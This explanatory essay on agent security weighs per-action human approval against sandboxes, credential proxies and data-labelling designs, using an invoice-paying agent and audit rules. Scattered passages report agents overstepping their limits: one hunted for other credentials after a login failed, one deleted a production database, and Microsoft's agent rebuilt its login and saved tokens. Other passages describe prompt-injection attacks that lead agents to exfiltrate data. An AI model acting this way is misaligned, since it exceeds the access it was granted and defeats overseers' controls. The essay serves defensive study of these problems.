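# Human approval of AI agents' actions: stand-in for missing safeguards or legitimate business control

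## How AI agents use tools, and how their actions are authorised

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and running actions through software tools, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a bank's payment system. Each action the agent requests is called a tool call. A mistaken or manipulated agent can delete files or send money, so most products check a tool call before it takes effect. The most common check is to ask a person for approval. Some security engineers think frequent approval requests are a bad sign, because they suggest that nobody has limited what the agent can access. But accountants and banks required people to approve payments long before AI agents existed, for reasons that have little to do with computer security.

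Suppose a company has given an agent the job of paying its suppliers' bills. The agent reads invoices as they arrive in a shared mailbox, runs scripts to compare them with purchase orders, emails suppliers when something doesn't match, and can send payments through the company's bank. A finance clerk assigns its tasks. One of this morning's invoices is for $48,000.

### One tool call, from proposal to effect

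A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot run the agent's matching script directly. Instead, it writes a structured request that names a tool (here, the command line) and gives its arguments (the command that starts the script). Separate software, called the harness, receives the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where commands run, and warns that having a harness does not in itself isolate anything. If the harness passes the request on, the command runs on a laptop, on a server or in a container, subject to any limits the operating system sets. The script may then contact another system, such as the company's ledger, which checks the script's credential and applies its own rules. The output returns to the model as text, and the model proposes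 its next call.

This can be stopped at four points before it does any harm. The model may decline to propose the call, or ask first. The harness may refuse the call, or hold it until someone answers. The operating system may block the file or network address that the script tries to use. Finally, the receiving system may reject the request, as when a bank refuses any payment above a set amount, regardless of why the agent sent it. After that, the harm can only be detected and repaired. OpenAI points out that shutting an agent down takes two steps, because stopping a task may leave its access tokens valid, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

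In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness by default asks the user before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another mode, which allows file reads and searches without asking. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later in version control. A second model decides whether to allow shell commands, web requests and anything outside the folder, unless the user has set a narrow rule that already allows them. If the model refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person what to do, or ends the process if there is no interface for asking.

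OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. One reason is that simple rules in the harness check the wording of a call. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a rule that bars Claude Code's file-reading tool from the folder with a user's private keys. The rule blocks that tool but doesn't stop a shell command from printing the same file.

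### Misusing permitted tools

Much of computer security is about keeping unauthorised people out of systems, but an agent with a valid login can use a tool in an unsafe or unintended way without exceeding its authorised privileges. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this tool misuse and places it second in its list of ten risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs". *OWASP ASI02* (Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues) restates the entry as covering agents that misuse legitimate tools because of prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or ambiguous instructions.

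A companion document, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), has a narrower definition, in which an attacker manipulates the agent. The wider definition fits recorded incidents better. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and none of the examples it gives involved an attacker. They include deleted remote branches of a code repository and attempted changes to a production database.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies text that leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses the email tool it already has to send the summary and the affected data outside the organisation. Every step is within policy, so a log of permission checks would contain no violations.

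What counts as misuse here depends on the permissions the agent was given. If the email tool could have written only to the organisation's own addresses, the last step would have been a failed attempt. Some tool misuse therefore happens because permissions are too wide, and narrowing them would prevent it. Other misuse is harder to prevent because the agent's job requires the same permission that it misuses.

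Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Excess initiative.** The agent understands the task and goes further than its user would have allowed. One agent hit a login error partway through a job and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent is wrong about what its action will touch, as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy and deletes it.
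- **Prompt injection.** Someone has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of its user. OWASP describes a doctored invoice that leads an expenses agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. OWASP's illustration is an agent that tampers with its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this cause in practice, though it tests every model for it.

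The categories can overlap. Sotiropoulos lists an incident on the coding platform Replit, in which an agent deleted a production database, under rogue agents, OWASP's heading for misaligned or compromised agents. It could about as easily be classed as excess initiative. Blocking a harmful action works whatever the cause, as Anthropic notes. But the cause matters when the block depends on a person's judgement, because a planted instruction can also shape what the agent tells that person. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker corrupts an assistant's memory, the assistant reports that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment.

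### Five ways to authorise an action

Organisations have several ways to decide whether an agent's action should go ahead, and most real systems mix them.

| Way of authorising | Who or what decides | When | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The person running the agent | As each call comes up | The clerk allows or denies each script, email and payment |
| Boundary | Whoever set the technical limit | In advance | Scripts run in one folder, with no network |
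| Standing rule | Whoever wrote the rule | In advance, for one kind of call | The agent may always open an invoice without asking |
| Automated reviewer | A second model | As each call comes up | The reviewer checks that an email to a supplier fits the clerk's task |
| Approval by a second person | Someone other than the person who started the action | Once the action is ready, before it takes effect | The finance manager releases a payment that the clerk and the agent prepared |

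Boundaries and standing rules are easy to confuse because both are set in advance. A boundary limits the effects an agent's actions can have. It is enforced outside the model and holds even if the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A standing rule determines which calls the harness allows, refuses or sends for approval. An allowlist can be a boundary, such as a list of the only network addresses a script can reach, or a standing rule that restricts nothing, such as a list of commands that skip the approval request.

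*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, observes that under a standing grant, a person exercises judgement when giving permission rather than when the agent acts. Someone who writes "may email suppliers" is approving emails that do not exist yet. AWS therefore recommends tying each grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of parameters, and advises against wildcard grants because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

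Under per-action approval, the same clerk can set an agent a task and click "allow" on the resulting payment. Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action before it takes effect, so the clerk cannot authorise the payment alone.

### Pauses that hold, and pauses that depend on the model

How often an agent has to stop for per-action approval depends on whether it runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and processes a program can reach. Without one, the harness has little information beyond the text of a command, so the cautious course is to ask about nearly every command. A sandboxed agent can work freely within those limits, and the harness need only ask when a call requires something outside them.

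Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. On a fresh installation, according to a UT Austin course, the agent can write within its workspace, has no network access, and requests approval to go further. The course's homework has students ask Codex to write a file outside the permitted folders, deny the request, and confirm that no file has appeared. This is a good test because it checks that a denial actually blocks the action. An accounts-payable agent set up the same way could run its matching script forty times in a morning without asking for approval, and ask only when a script needed the network.

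An approval requirement can also be much weaker than it looks if it exists only in the agent's instructions. OpenAI says that "instructions alone are a weak defense." Suppose the company instructs the agent to check with the finance manager before sending any payment. The agent will comply on most days, so the requirement will look like a reliable control. But the model itself has to initiate the check, so the same mistake or planted instruction that causes a bad payment can also cause the agent not to ask.

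An enforced pause takes place outside the model. AWS describes a workflow that issues a token and halts. A separate application, which holds the necessary credentials, shows the pending action to a reviewer and returns the token with a yes or a no. If no one answers in time, the operation is usually blocked. Nothing the agent writes can bypass this pause, provided the agent has no other route to the bank. That condition is worth checking separately, because Anthropic has observed an agent looking for other credentials after a login failed.

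Automated reviewers are hard to place in this scheme. The one in Claude Code can block tool calls, so its pause is enforced, but it is a model reading a transcript and may judge wrongly. OpenAI treats a review model as an advisory check that is useful for spotting ambiguity, and says such checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

### A script and a payment

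Under per-action approval, the clerk can see the same kind of prompt, with the same two buttons, when deciding whether the agent may run a script and when deciding whether the company should pay a supplier $48,000.

Whether to approve the script depends on what it could damage. The clerk probably cannot read the code, but doesn't need to if the script has the right limits. If it runs in a folder that holds only copies of this morning's invoices, with no network access and no bank credential, the worst it can do to the company's data is spoil the copies. Whoever sets those limits settles the question for this script and for later ones run under the same limits. Without them, the clerk has to make a difficult judgement many times a day.

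Technical limits are less useful for the payment. The bank connection can refuse payments above $50,000 or to accounts not on a list of known suppliers, but a $48,000 payment to a known supplier passes both tests. Whether the company should make it depends on whether the goods arrived, whether the price is the agreed one, and whether someone with authority over the money wants to spend it. Software can help check the first two by comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery record, but it cannot supply the authority. In a similar example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but the payment would still commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make.

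The two questions are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the matching script has the bank credential, approving a request to run it also approves payments, even though the request doesn't look like a payment request. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. That outcome is a spoilt copy if the script can only work in its folder, but it could be any payment the bank allows if the script has the credential.

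OWASP describes an assistant that follows a planted instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user then wires the money. A technical check that compared the account details with those the company had already verified would catch the swap without requiring human judgement.

When an agent asks a person for approval, is that person making up for a missing sandbox, allowlist or narrow credential, or making a decision that belongs to someone with authority over the company's money? If the approval replaces a missing limit, does it protect the company as well as the limit would have?

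## What a compensating control is, and the argument against approving every action

A compensating control is a safeguard that a company uses in place of a security requirement it cannot meet. Auditors often encounter these controls and have written rules for when to accept one. The rules are older than AI agents, but they suit a clerk who approves an agent's scripts because nobody has set up a sandbox.

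### What auditors accept as a substitute

The most detailed rules come from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which sets security standards for companies that handle payment card data. Its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, allows a compensating control only when a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a requirement as written. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must also go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements, offset the added risk of not meeting the original one, and keep working in future. An assessor reviews it every year.

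The constraint has to be real. *All About INFI*, by O'Connor and Bloomfield of the council's staff, excludes poor planning and business convenience as reasons. A company that could meet the requirement but prefers another method has to use the customized approach instead. PCI SSC's June 2026 guidance describes that approach as designed for organisations that have dedicated risk management staff and can build and test their own controls.

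NIST, the US standards agency, accepts more reasons for using a substitute control. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), written for federal systems, allows one when the original control is technically infeasible, costs too much or would interfere with the organisation's work. The substitute must give "equivalent or comparable protection", and the organisation must assess and accept the risk of using it. NIST also allows manual procedures to replace automated mechanisms that aren't available. A clerk who reads each script when there is no sandbox is doing roughly this.

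Financial auditors compare a compensating control with the size of the possible harm, whereas a PCI DSS assessor compares it with the control it replaces. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2201*, an auditor who finds a faulty control asks whether a compensating control is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. A monthly review that would catch a $2 million error but miss a $48,000 one might be enough at a large company.

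### Extra layers, and controls that fail in use

A safeguard can also reduce risk without replacing another one. NIST notes that protection usually comes from several controls that reinforce one another, so that one can fail without necessarily weakening the whole. If the accounts-payable agent runs its scripts in a sandbox and the clerk also glances at each new script, the clerk's check is an extra layer and doesn't need to be as good as the sandbox. Without the sandbox, the clerk's check becomes a substitute for it, even though the prompt on the screen is the same.

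A compensating control can be preventive or detective. The PCAOB describes preventive controls as aiming to stop an error or fraud, and detective controls as aiming to find one that has already happened. An approval request is preventive, and a review of yesterday's log is detective. NIST suggests that an organisation too small to separate duties might compensate by auditing more often, which is a detective control. But a detective control is a poor substitute when an agent can email customer records to a stranger, because finding the email the next day doesn't undo the disclosure.

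Auditors also distinguish between a control's design and its operation. In the PCAOB's terms, the design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would miss its objective even when everyone followed it. The operation is deficient if people don't carry out a well-designed control as designed, or if the person doing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly.

Per-action approval can fail in its design or in its operation. If the request shows the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, even an expert couldn't judge it, so the design is at fault. If the request shows the full script, but the clerk reviewing it can't read code or has stopped reading by the thirtieth request, the operation is at fault. Training might help a clerk who can't read code, but it won't help anyone judge a file that the request leaves out.

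### Per-action approval under the PCI DSS criteria

Suppose the company has no sandbox for its agent and relies on the clerk to approve each script. PCI DSS would apply only if the agent handled card data, but its criteria are still the strictest test available for a substitute control.

The company probably wouldn't get as far as the criteria, because it has no constraint to document. Claude Code and Codex both come with a sandbox, so running without one is usually a choice. Presenting it as a choice under the customized approach wouldn't help either, because that approach also requires a company to meet the requirement's objective and to prove by testing that it does.

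If there were a genuine constraint, approval would easily meet some of the criteria. It matches the intent of the sandbox, because the clerk and the sandbox both serve to keep the agent away from things it shouldn't touch. Approval also goes above and beyond other requirements, as long as the company introduced it for this gap. PCI SSC gives the example of a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted. The company's password complexity rules can't compensate for this, because they are already required and don't stop anyone from intercepting a password. Similarly, the finance manager's release of each payment can't make up for a missing sandbox, because the company needs that release anyway and it doesn't stop a script from reading private files.

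Rigour is harder for approval to match. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox in Claude Code restricts both a command and any program it starts. The clerk sees a line or two of text before any of those programs run. Approval can be as rigorous as a boundary only when the request shows the action's whole effect. An email to one supplier could meet that condition if the clerk sees the address, text and attachments, but a script that downloads and runs other software could not.

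A compensating control must provide a similar level of defence to the safeguard it replaces, and approval does worst on this requirement. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had a catch rate of 13.6% on clearly dangerous commands. A sandbox that let through 86% of forbidden actions would be considered broken. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an expert guarding a system they care about might do much better, but a company that wanted to rely on its experts would have to show that they do.

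Asking the experts whether they read the requests isn't enough to show that their approval works as a control. The PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest kind of evidence about a control and says it is never sufficient alone. A clean record isn't enough either, because an auditor judges a deficiency by what could reasonably go wrong, whether or not it has. A better test would mix harmless fake requests with the real ones and count the refusals, much as Anthropic's experiment did. Someone who didn't design the approval process should run the test. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026), an audit firm's guide to the June guidance, notes that an assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot also assess it.

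The remaining questions are how to address the added risk and whether approval will keep working. Without a sandbox, an approved script can read whatever the clerk's account can read, including any saved passwords, and the clerk's approval doesn't limit the damage afterwards. The company would have to reduce that risk by other means, perhaps by taking the bank credential off the machine and backing up the ledger. Compensating controls are normally combined in this way. When a company can't yet patch a flaw, for example, PCI SSC suggests a combination of separating the network, restricting which devices can connect, and monitoring the traffic. Approval could be part of such a combination if it keeps working. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, so the company would also need to keep the number of requests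 low.

Approval could therefore qualify as a compensating control for a few actions a day, if a competent person can see everything each action will do and other measures limit the damage from a wrong decision. It does not qualify when a clerk has to approve forty scripts in a morning.

### The argument and its two readings

Many people who work on agent security think the forty requests are themselves a sign of trouble. Their reasoning can be set out in four premises:

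1. A substitute control must protect about as well as the control it replaces.
2. A boundary could settle most of what agents ask people to approve.
3. People who receive these requests often miss the dangerous ones.
4. Constant requests lead users to loosen the boundaries they have.

The conclusion is that constant requests for approval indicate a missing boundary.

Each of the last three premises has some evidence behind it. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. The 13.6% catch rate supports the premise about missed dangers. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* supports the premise about loosened limits. In it, a journalist describes trying Claude Code, quickly getting annoyed by its requests, and giving it blanket permission to run many common commands.

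On a weak reading of the conclusion, constant requests are a reason to check what the agent keeps asking and whether a technical limit could make those requests unnecessary. On a strong reading, constant requests prove that the system is badly designed, and approval is no real protection.

Anthropic holds the weak reading. It warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention, but its sandbox still prompts the user when the agent tries to go outside the sandbox's limits, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Understanding AI similarly favors giving an agent only the access its task requires and reviewing the finished work. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that per-action approval is not a reliable *primary* safeguard at scale, which leaves room for it as a secondary one. Lecture slides from UT Austin call it a common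 misunderstanding that an agent is safer the more often it asks for approval.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, comes closest to the strong reading. Its *How to Secure AI Agents* (2026) states, "Permission prompts are a user experience pattern, not a security control." Docker's *The 3Cs* adds that asking for confirmation of every action undermines the security it is meant to provide. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But the programmer Simon Willison takes nearly as strong a view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's announcement. He thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, and he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

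Docker's sentence goes too far if "control" has its usual meaning in auditing. When the harness enforces the pause and a person sometimes rejects an action, the approval stops some harmful actions. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it is a control that operates badly, which is a serious criticism but different from Docker's.

### Whether the conclusion follows

PCI SSC's and NIST's rules give good support to the premise that a substitute must protect about as well as the original. One of the premise's two limits is that it assumes somebody required the original control. Rules for agents are still new. NIST did not propose sets of controls for systems with one or several agents until August 2025, in its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. A company that runs an agent without a sandbox may not be breaking any rule, so the premise applies to it as good sense and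 by analogy.

The other limit comes from the financial auditors' measure. If a substitute only has to be good enough for the harm at stake, a weak one will sometimes do. Suppose an agent edits a draft newsletter, and an editor approves each change without much attention. The editor is a worse safeguard than a sandbox would be, but the worst outcome is a bad draft. The premise is too demanding for that agent, though not for one that runs scripts on a machine where the bank credential is stored.

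The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker. The facts that approval is a poor substitute and that people miss dangerous requests don't show whether a boundary is missing in a particular case. Only the premise that boundaries could settle *most* requests bears on that question, and it allows for some requests that boundaries couldn't settle. At the rate Anthropic reported, an agent that made 100 requests a day without a sandbox would make about 16 with one. A sandboxed agent with six times as much work would also make about 100, so somebody who saw only the daily total couldn't tell which agent had the sandbox.

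The content of the requests is much more informative than the number. Forty requests to run the matching script point to a missing sandbox, but forty requests for a manager to release payments are appropriate if the company has forty payments to make. The conclusion holds for requests that a boundary could have settled. This narrower version is close to a truism, but it is useful because it gives the company a reason to sort its requests before deciding what is wrong.

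A lack of requests isn't reassuring in itself, because the agent may be well confined or its user may have switched the requests off. So the weak reading holds only if somebody looks at what the agent is asking. The strong reading fails because a badly designed system and a well-designed payment process can both produce a long queue of approval requests.

### Approval as one layer among several

Defenders of approval can reply that nobody intends it to work alone. Security engineers expect individual controls to fail, so they add more. On this view, a clerk who catches only one dangerous command in seven is still useful, because that command would otherwise have run.

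Approval is defensible as an addition to a boundary such as a sandbox. Suppose a sandbox stops 90 of every 100 dangerous commands. A clerk with the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers, about 14%, would stop one or two of the remaining ten. Without the sandbox, the same clerk would let 86 of the 100 through. The clerk therefore adds a little protection to a sandbox but is a poor substitute for one. The added protection may be even smaller in practice, because commands that get past a sandbox use files and addresses that the agent has permission to use, and will tend to look ordinary.

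Adding an approval layer can also weaken other limits, because frequent requests may lead the clerk to grant blanket permissions that override them. Resilient Cyber, which argues for layers, recommends combining fixed limits, such as allowlists, with software that monitors the agent, and advises companies not to depend on people approving each step.

A person can stay in charge without approving every action. For software development, PCI SSC's *AI Principles* calls for a human who is involved in and responsible for the whole process, but AI systems may still carry out the individual steps of writing, testing and deploying the software.

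### Approval as a way to build the allowlist

A company that has just installed an agent doesn't know which network addresses the agent will need, and approval requests are one way to find out. The sandbox that Anthropic describes sends the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on connections to approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones. A well-designed system might therefore produce many requests in the first week or two, which would be a sign that someone is setting limits on what the agent can reach.

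If so, the agent should ask less often as the list fills up. If it is still asking about the same address in its second month, probably nobody is recording the answers.

Learning from approvals can turn a careless "yes" into a permanent rule, which can do damage for as long as it lasts rather than just once. Rules also tend to allow more than the request that prompted them. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that allow a whole programming language's interpreter, such as any Python command, which in practice allows nearly anything. Somebody should review the rules before they become permanent.

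The company could also avoid most of the requests by running the agent for a few days on copies of old invoices while the sandbox blocks and records every unknown address. An administrator could then review the record in one sitting, with more time for each address than a clerk has in the middle of a task.

### Approval as a temporary measure on old systems

Some systems don't allow narrow limits. An old ledger may have only one kind of login, which can do everything. Brightwave's *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* describes a company whose research agents run in disposable containers with no real credentials. Its customers want the same agents to work on their laptops too, for instance by operating a desktop application to get a figure out of a legacy tool. The container can't limit what the agents do on those laptops.

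This is a good objection, and the audit rules already allow for it. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0* notes that companies often use compensating controls for a legacy system or process that they can't update. NIST adds that a substitute adopted for technical reasons may last only until the organisation updates the system. Human approval can reasonably serve as a temporary substitute of this kind.

Before relying on human approval, the company should check whether it can put a narrow credential in front of a system that doesn't offer one. Anthropic does something like this in the web version of Claude Code. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy attaches the real access token only after checking, for example, that the agent is sending its code to the right branch of the repository. A similar proxy could sit between the accounts-payable agent and an old ledger,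 letting the agent look up orders and refusing everything else. This wouldn't work if the proxy couldn't tell from the ledger's commands whether the agent was looking something up or changing it.

Suppose that is the case here, and that a new version of the ledger with read-only logins is due in March. PCI SSC requires companies to complete a worksheet for each compensating control. The company could fill in the same headings for its agent and add an end date to reflect NIST's point about temporary controls.

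| Heading | Entry for the old ledger |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The ledger has one login, and the same commands can read records or change them |
| Compensating control | The harness holds every ledger command until a bookkeeper who knows the system has read it in full and approved it |
| Objective | The agent reads purchase orders and changes nothing |
| Added risk | A wrongly approved command could alter or delete records, so the company backs up the ledger every night and compares totals each morning |
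| Validation | Each month, someone who didn't set up the approvals mixes in harmless fake commands and counts how many the bookkeeper refuses |
| Maintenance | The agent stops after twenty requests in a day, and a manager finds out why it needed so many |
| End date | The day the read-only login becomes available |

The validation entry could end the arrangement early. If the bookkeeper approves most of the fake commands, the company doesn't have a compensating control, and it should take the agent off the ledger and have a person look up the orders until March. The end date matters because the constraint is gone once the read-only login exists. If the company then keeps the old login and the approvals because nobody scheduled the change, it is relying on poor planning, which O'Connor and Bloomfield exclude.

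## What sandboxes, allowlists and narrow credentials can settle without asking

If an agent has a read-only login to a ledger, nobody needs to approve its lookups, because the ledger will reject any command that would change a record. Sandboxes and allowlists remove the need for approval in much the same way, and some newer designs also limit where data can end up.

### Why a sandbox has to cover both files and the network

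Programs open files and network connections through the operating system, which can refuse the request. Claude Code's sandbox relies on this, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and it has no direct access to the network.

Restricting only files or only network access gives weak protection. Suppose an attacker has altered the accounts-payable agent's matching script. If the sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open, the script can send out anything it can read, such as the private keys the clerk's machine uses to log in elsewhere. If the sandbox restricts the network but not files, the script can't send anything yet, but it can add a line to a startup file that runs the next time the clerk opens a terminal, outside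 the sandbox and with full network access. It could also edit Claude Code's settings to give itself more access on the next run.

Most agents need some network access, so the sandbox lets traffic out only through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each site's name against an allowlist. The list starts empty. The proxy asks the user about unlisted sites or, under a stricter setting, refuses them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for the company's own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

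A site's name shows only roughly where data is going. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a script sends. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data leak out. Attackers can open accounts there too, so data sent to an allowed site may still reach them.

By default, a sandboxed command can also read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless someone lists those files as off limits. So a company that only switches the sandbox on has not hidden its bank credential from the agent's scripts.

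### Credentials the agent can use but not read

In an account of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, Microsoft describes an early test in which the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, rebuilt the login procedure, and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. The researcher's involvement did not stop the agent, because the login looked like a routine step.

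Microsoft responded by moving the harness out of the agent's reach and no longer giving the agent real credentials. The agent's tools now run in a small virtual machine. When one of them needs to log in, it receives a meaningless placeholder. A proxy outside the machine checks that the request matches what the placeholder was issued for, then swaps in a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and then expires. A placeholder for sending code to one repository won't work for another on the same site, a restriction that a list of allowed site names can't enforce.

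Claude Code has a similar optional feature, although its placeholders last for a whole session. It needs a proxy that can decrypt traffic. Without one, the placeholder reaches the other system unchanged and the login fails.

This protects credentials that the company issues to the agent, but not secrets that the agent finds while working. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's password in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

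### Rules about amounts, payees and recipients

A boundary can also check the details of a tool call. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes several research systems, including Progent, which generates rules about which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. Another, Conleash, reuses a person's earlier approval only while the tool and its arguments stay within set limits.

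The bank's $50,000 cap and its list of known suppliers are rules of this kind. But the cap applies to each payment, so an agent could still send ten payments of $48,000 and spend $480,000 in a morning. The company also needs a daily cap, with the running total kept by the bank or by software the agent can't change.

These rules check a value, not how the agent got it. An email to a known supplier passes a rule about recipients even if the agent has pasted in a competitor's prices. To stop that email, the software would have to track where the text came from.

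### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to each piece of data, recording its source and who may see it, and checking the label before the data reaches a tool. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which a team led by Edoardo Debenedetti introduced in 2025. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's, to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

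1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing from outside, and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from an untrusted document, it calls a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
3. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy.

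Suppose the clerk tells such an agent to pay this morning's invoices if they match an order. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees it. It might still cause the second model to return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's. But the label shows where the number came from, so the policy can refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice rather than the company's own supplier records.

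With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and prompt-injection attacks. They also ran their own agent, RANDORI, which tracks data in a similar way. Each agent attempted sixteen tasks three times.

| Design | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
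|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| RANDORI, checks always on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

With its checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed little more than half as many tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to several agents working together, predicts that this gap will narrow as models get better at planning and writing code. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because both models got the same score once the checks were on. Garby and colleagues blame the policy, which is so strict that many of the tasks are impossible.

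RANDORI avoids most of the loss by allowing exceptions. Its planning model can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in the program, but only before the agent has read anything from outside. The attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. With just sixteen tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way, so the gap between RANDORI and CaMeL without its checks is weak evidence of a real difference.

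A rival design in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks as CaMeL when both had their policies on. Garby and colleagues cite a much smaller gap, with the rival design completing 8 of 21 tasks and CaMeL 7. They also note that the rival design completed 15 with its policies off, so its policies reduce task completion about as much as CaMeL's do. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even without policies, which suggests that those attacks are too easy to show what the policies add.

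Part of the difficulty is that labels spread from what a model reads to what it writes. When a language model reads several documents and writes an answer, nobody can yet reliably tell which documents influenced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the answer must therefore carry the labels of everything the model read. After an agent reads one untrusted invoice, most of what it writes counts as untrusted too.

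Researchers have found ways to reduce this problem. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected an output. In a test with a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. *APPA* (2026) looks for another permitted way to finish a task when a label blocks the first one. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. A company can also divide the work among several agents so that fewer of them touch untrusted data. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that no arrangement of agents prevents the loss entirely. It also finds that these systems need a way to remove a label when that is safe, so somebody has to decide when it is.

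Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, and fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working. None let users label data by how much they trust it.

### How many requests boundaries remove

Ordinary sandboxes already remove most approval requests, at least for coding agents. Anthropic's 84% reduction in permission prompts came from its own staff's use of Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's published snapshot of its internal Codex use stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in fourteen, needed to go outside it, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval.

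The two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared the number of prompts with and without a sandbox. OpenAI counted the share of all actions that stayed inside the sandbox, and some of those, such as reading a file, might not have caused a prompt even without the sandbox. OpenAI calls its snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up.

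Neither figure is a good measure of safety, since giving an agent unrestricted access would remove all of the requests and all of the protection. Judging the sandbox would require knowing how many harmful actions it blocked and how many it let through, which a count of prompts doesn't show. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent hiding its aims might do harm inside the sandbox, where their reviewing model doesn't check its actions.

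The figures may also be a poor guide to other kinds of work. A coding agent can do most of its job in one folder, while an accounts-payable agent can match invoices in a folder but has to send emails and payments outside the sandbox.

### Letting the user's own actions grant access

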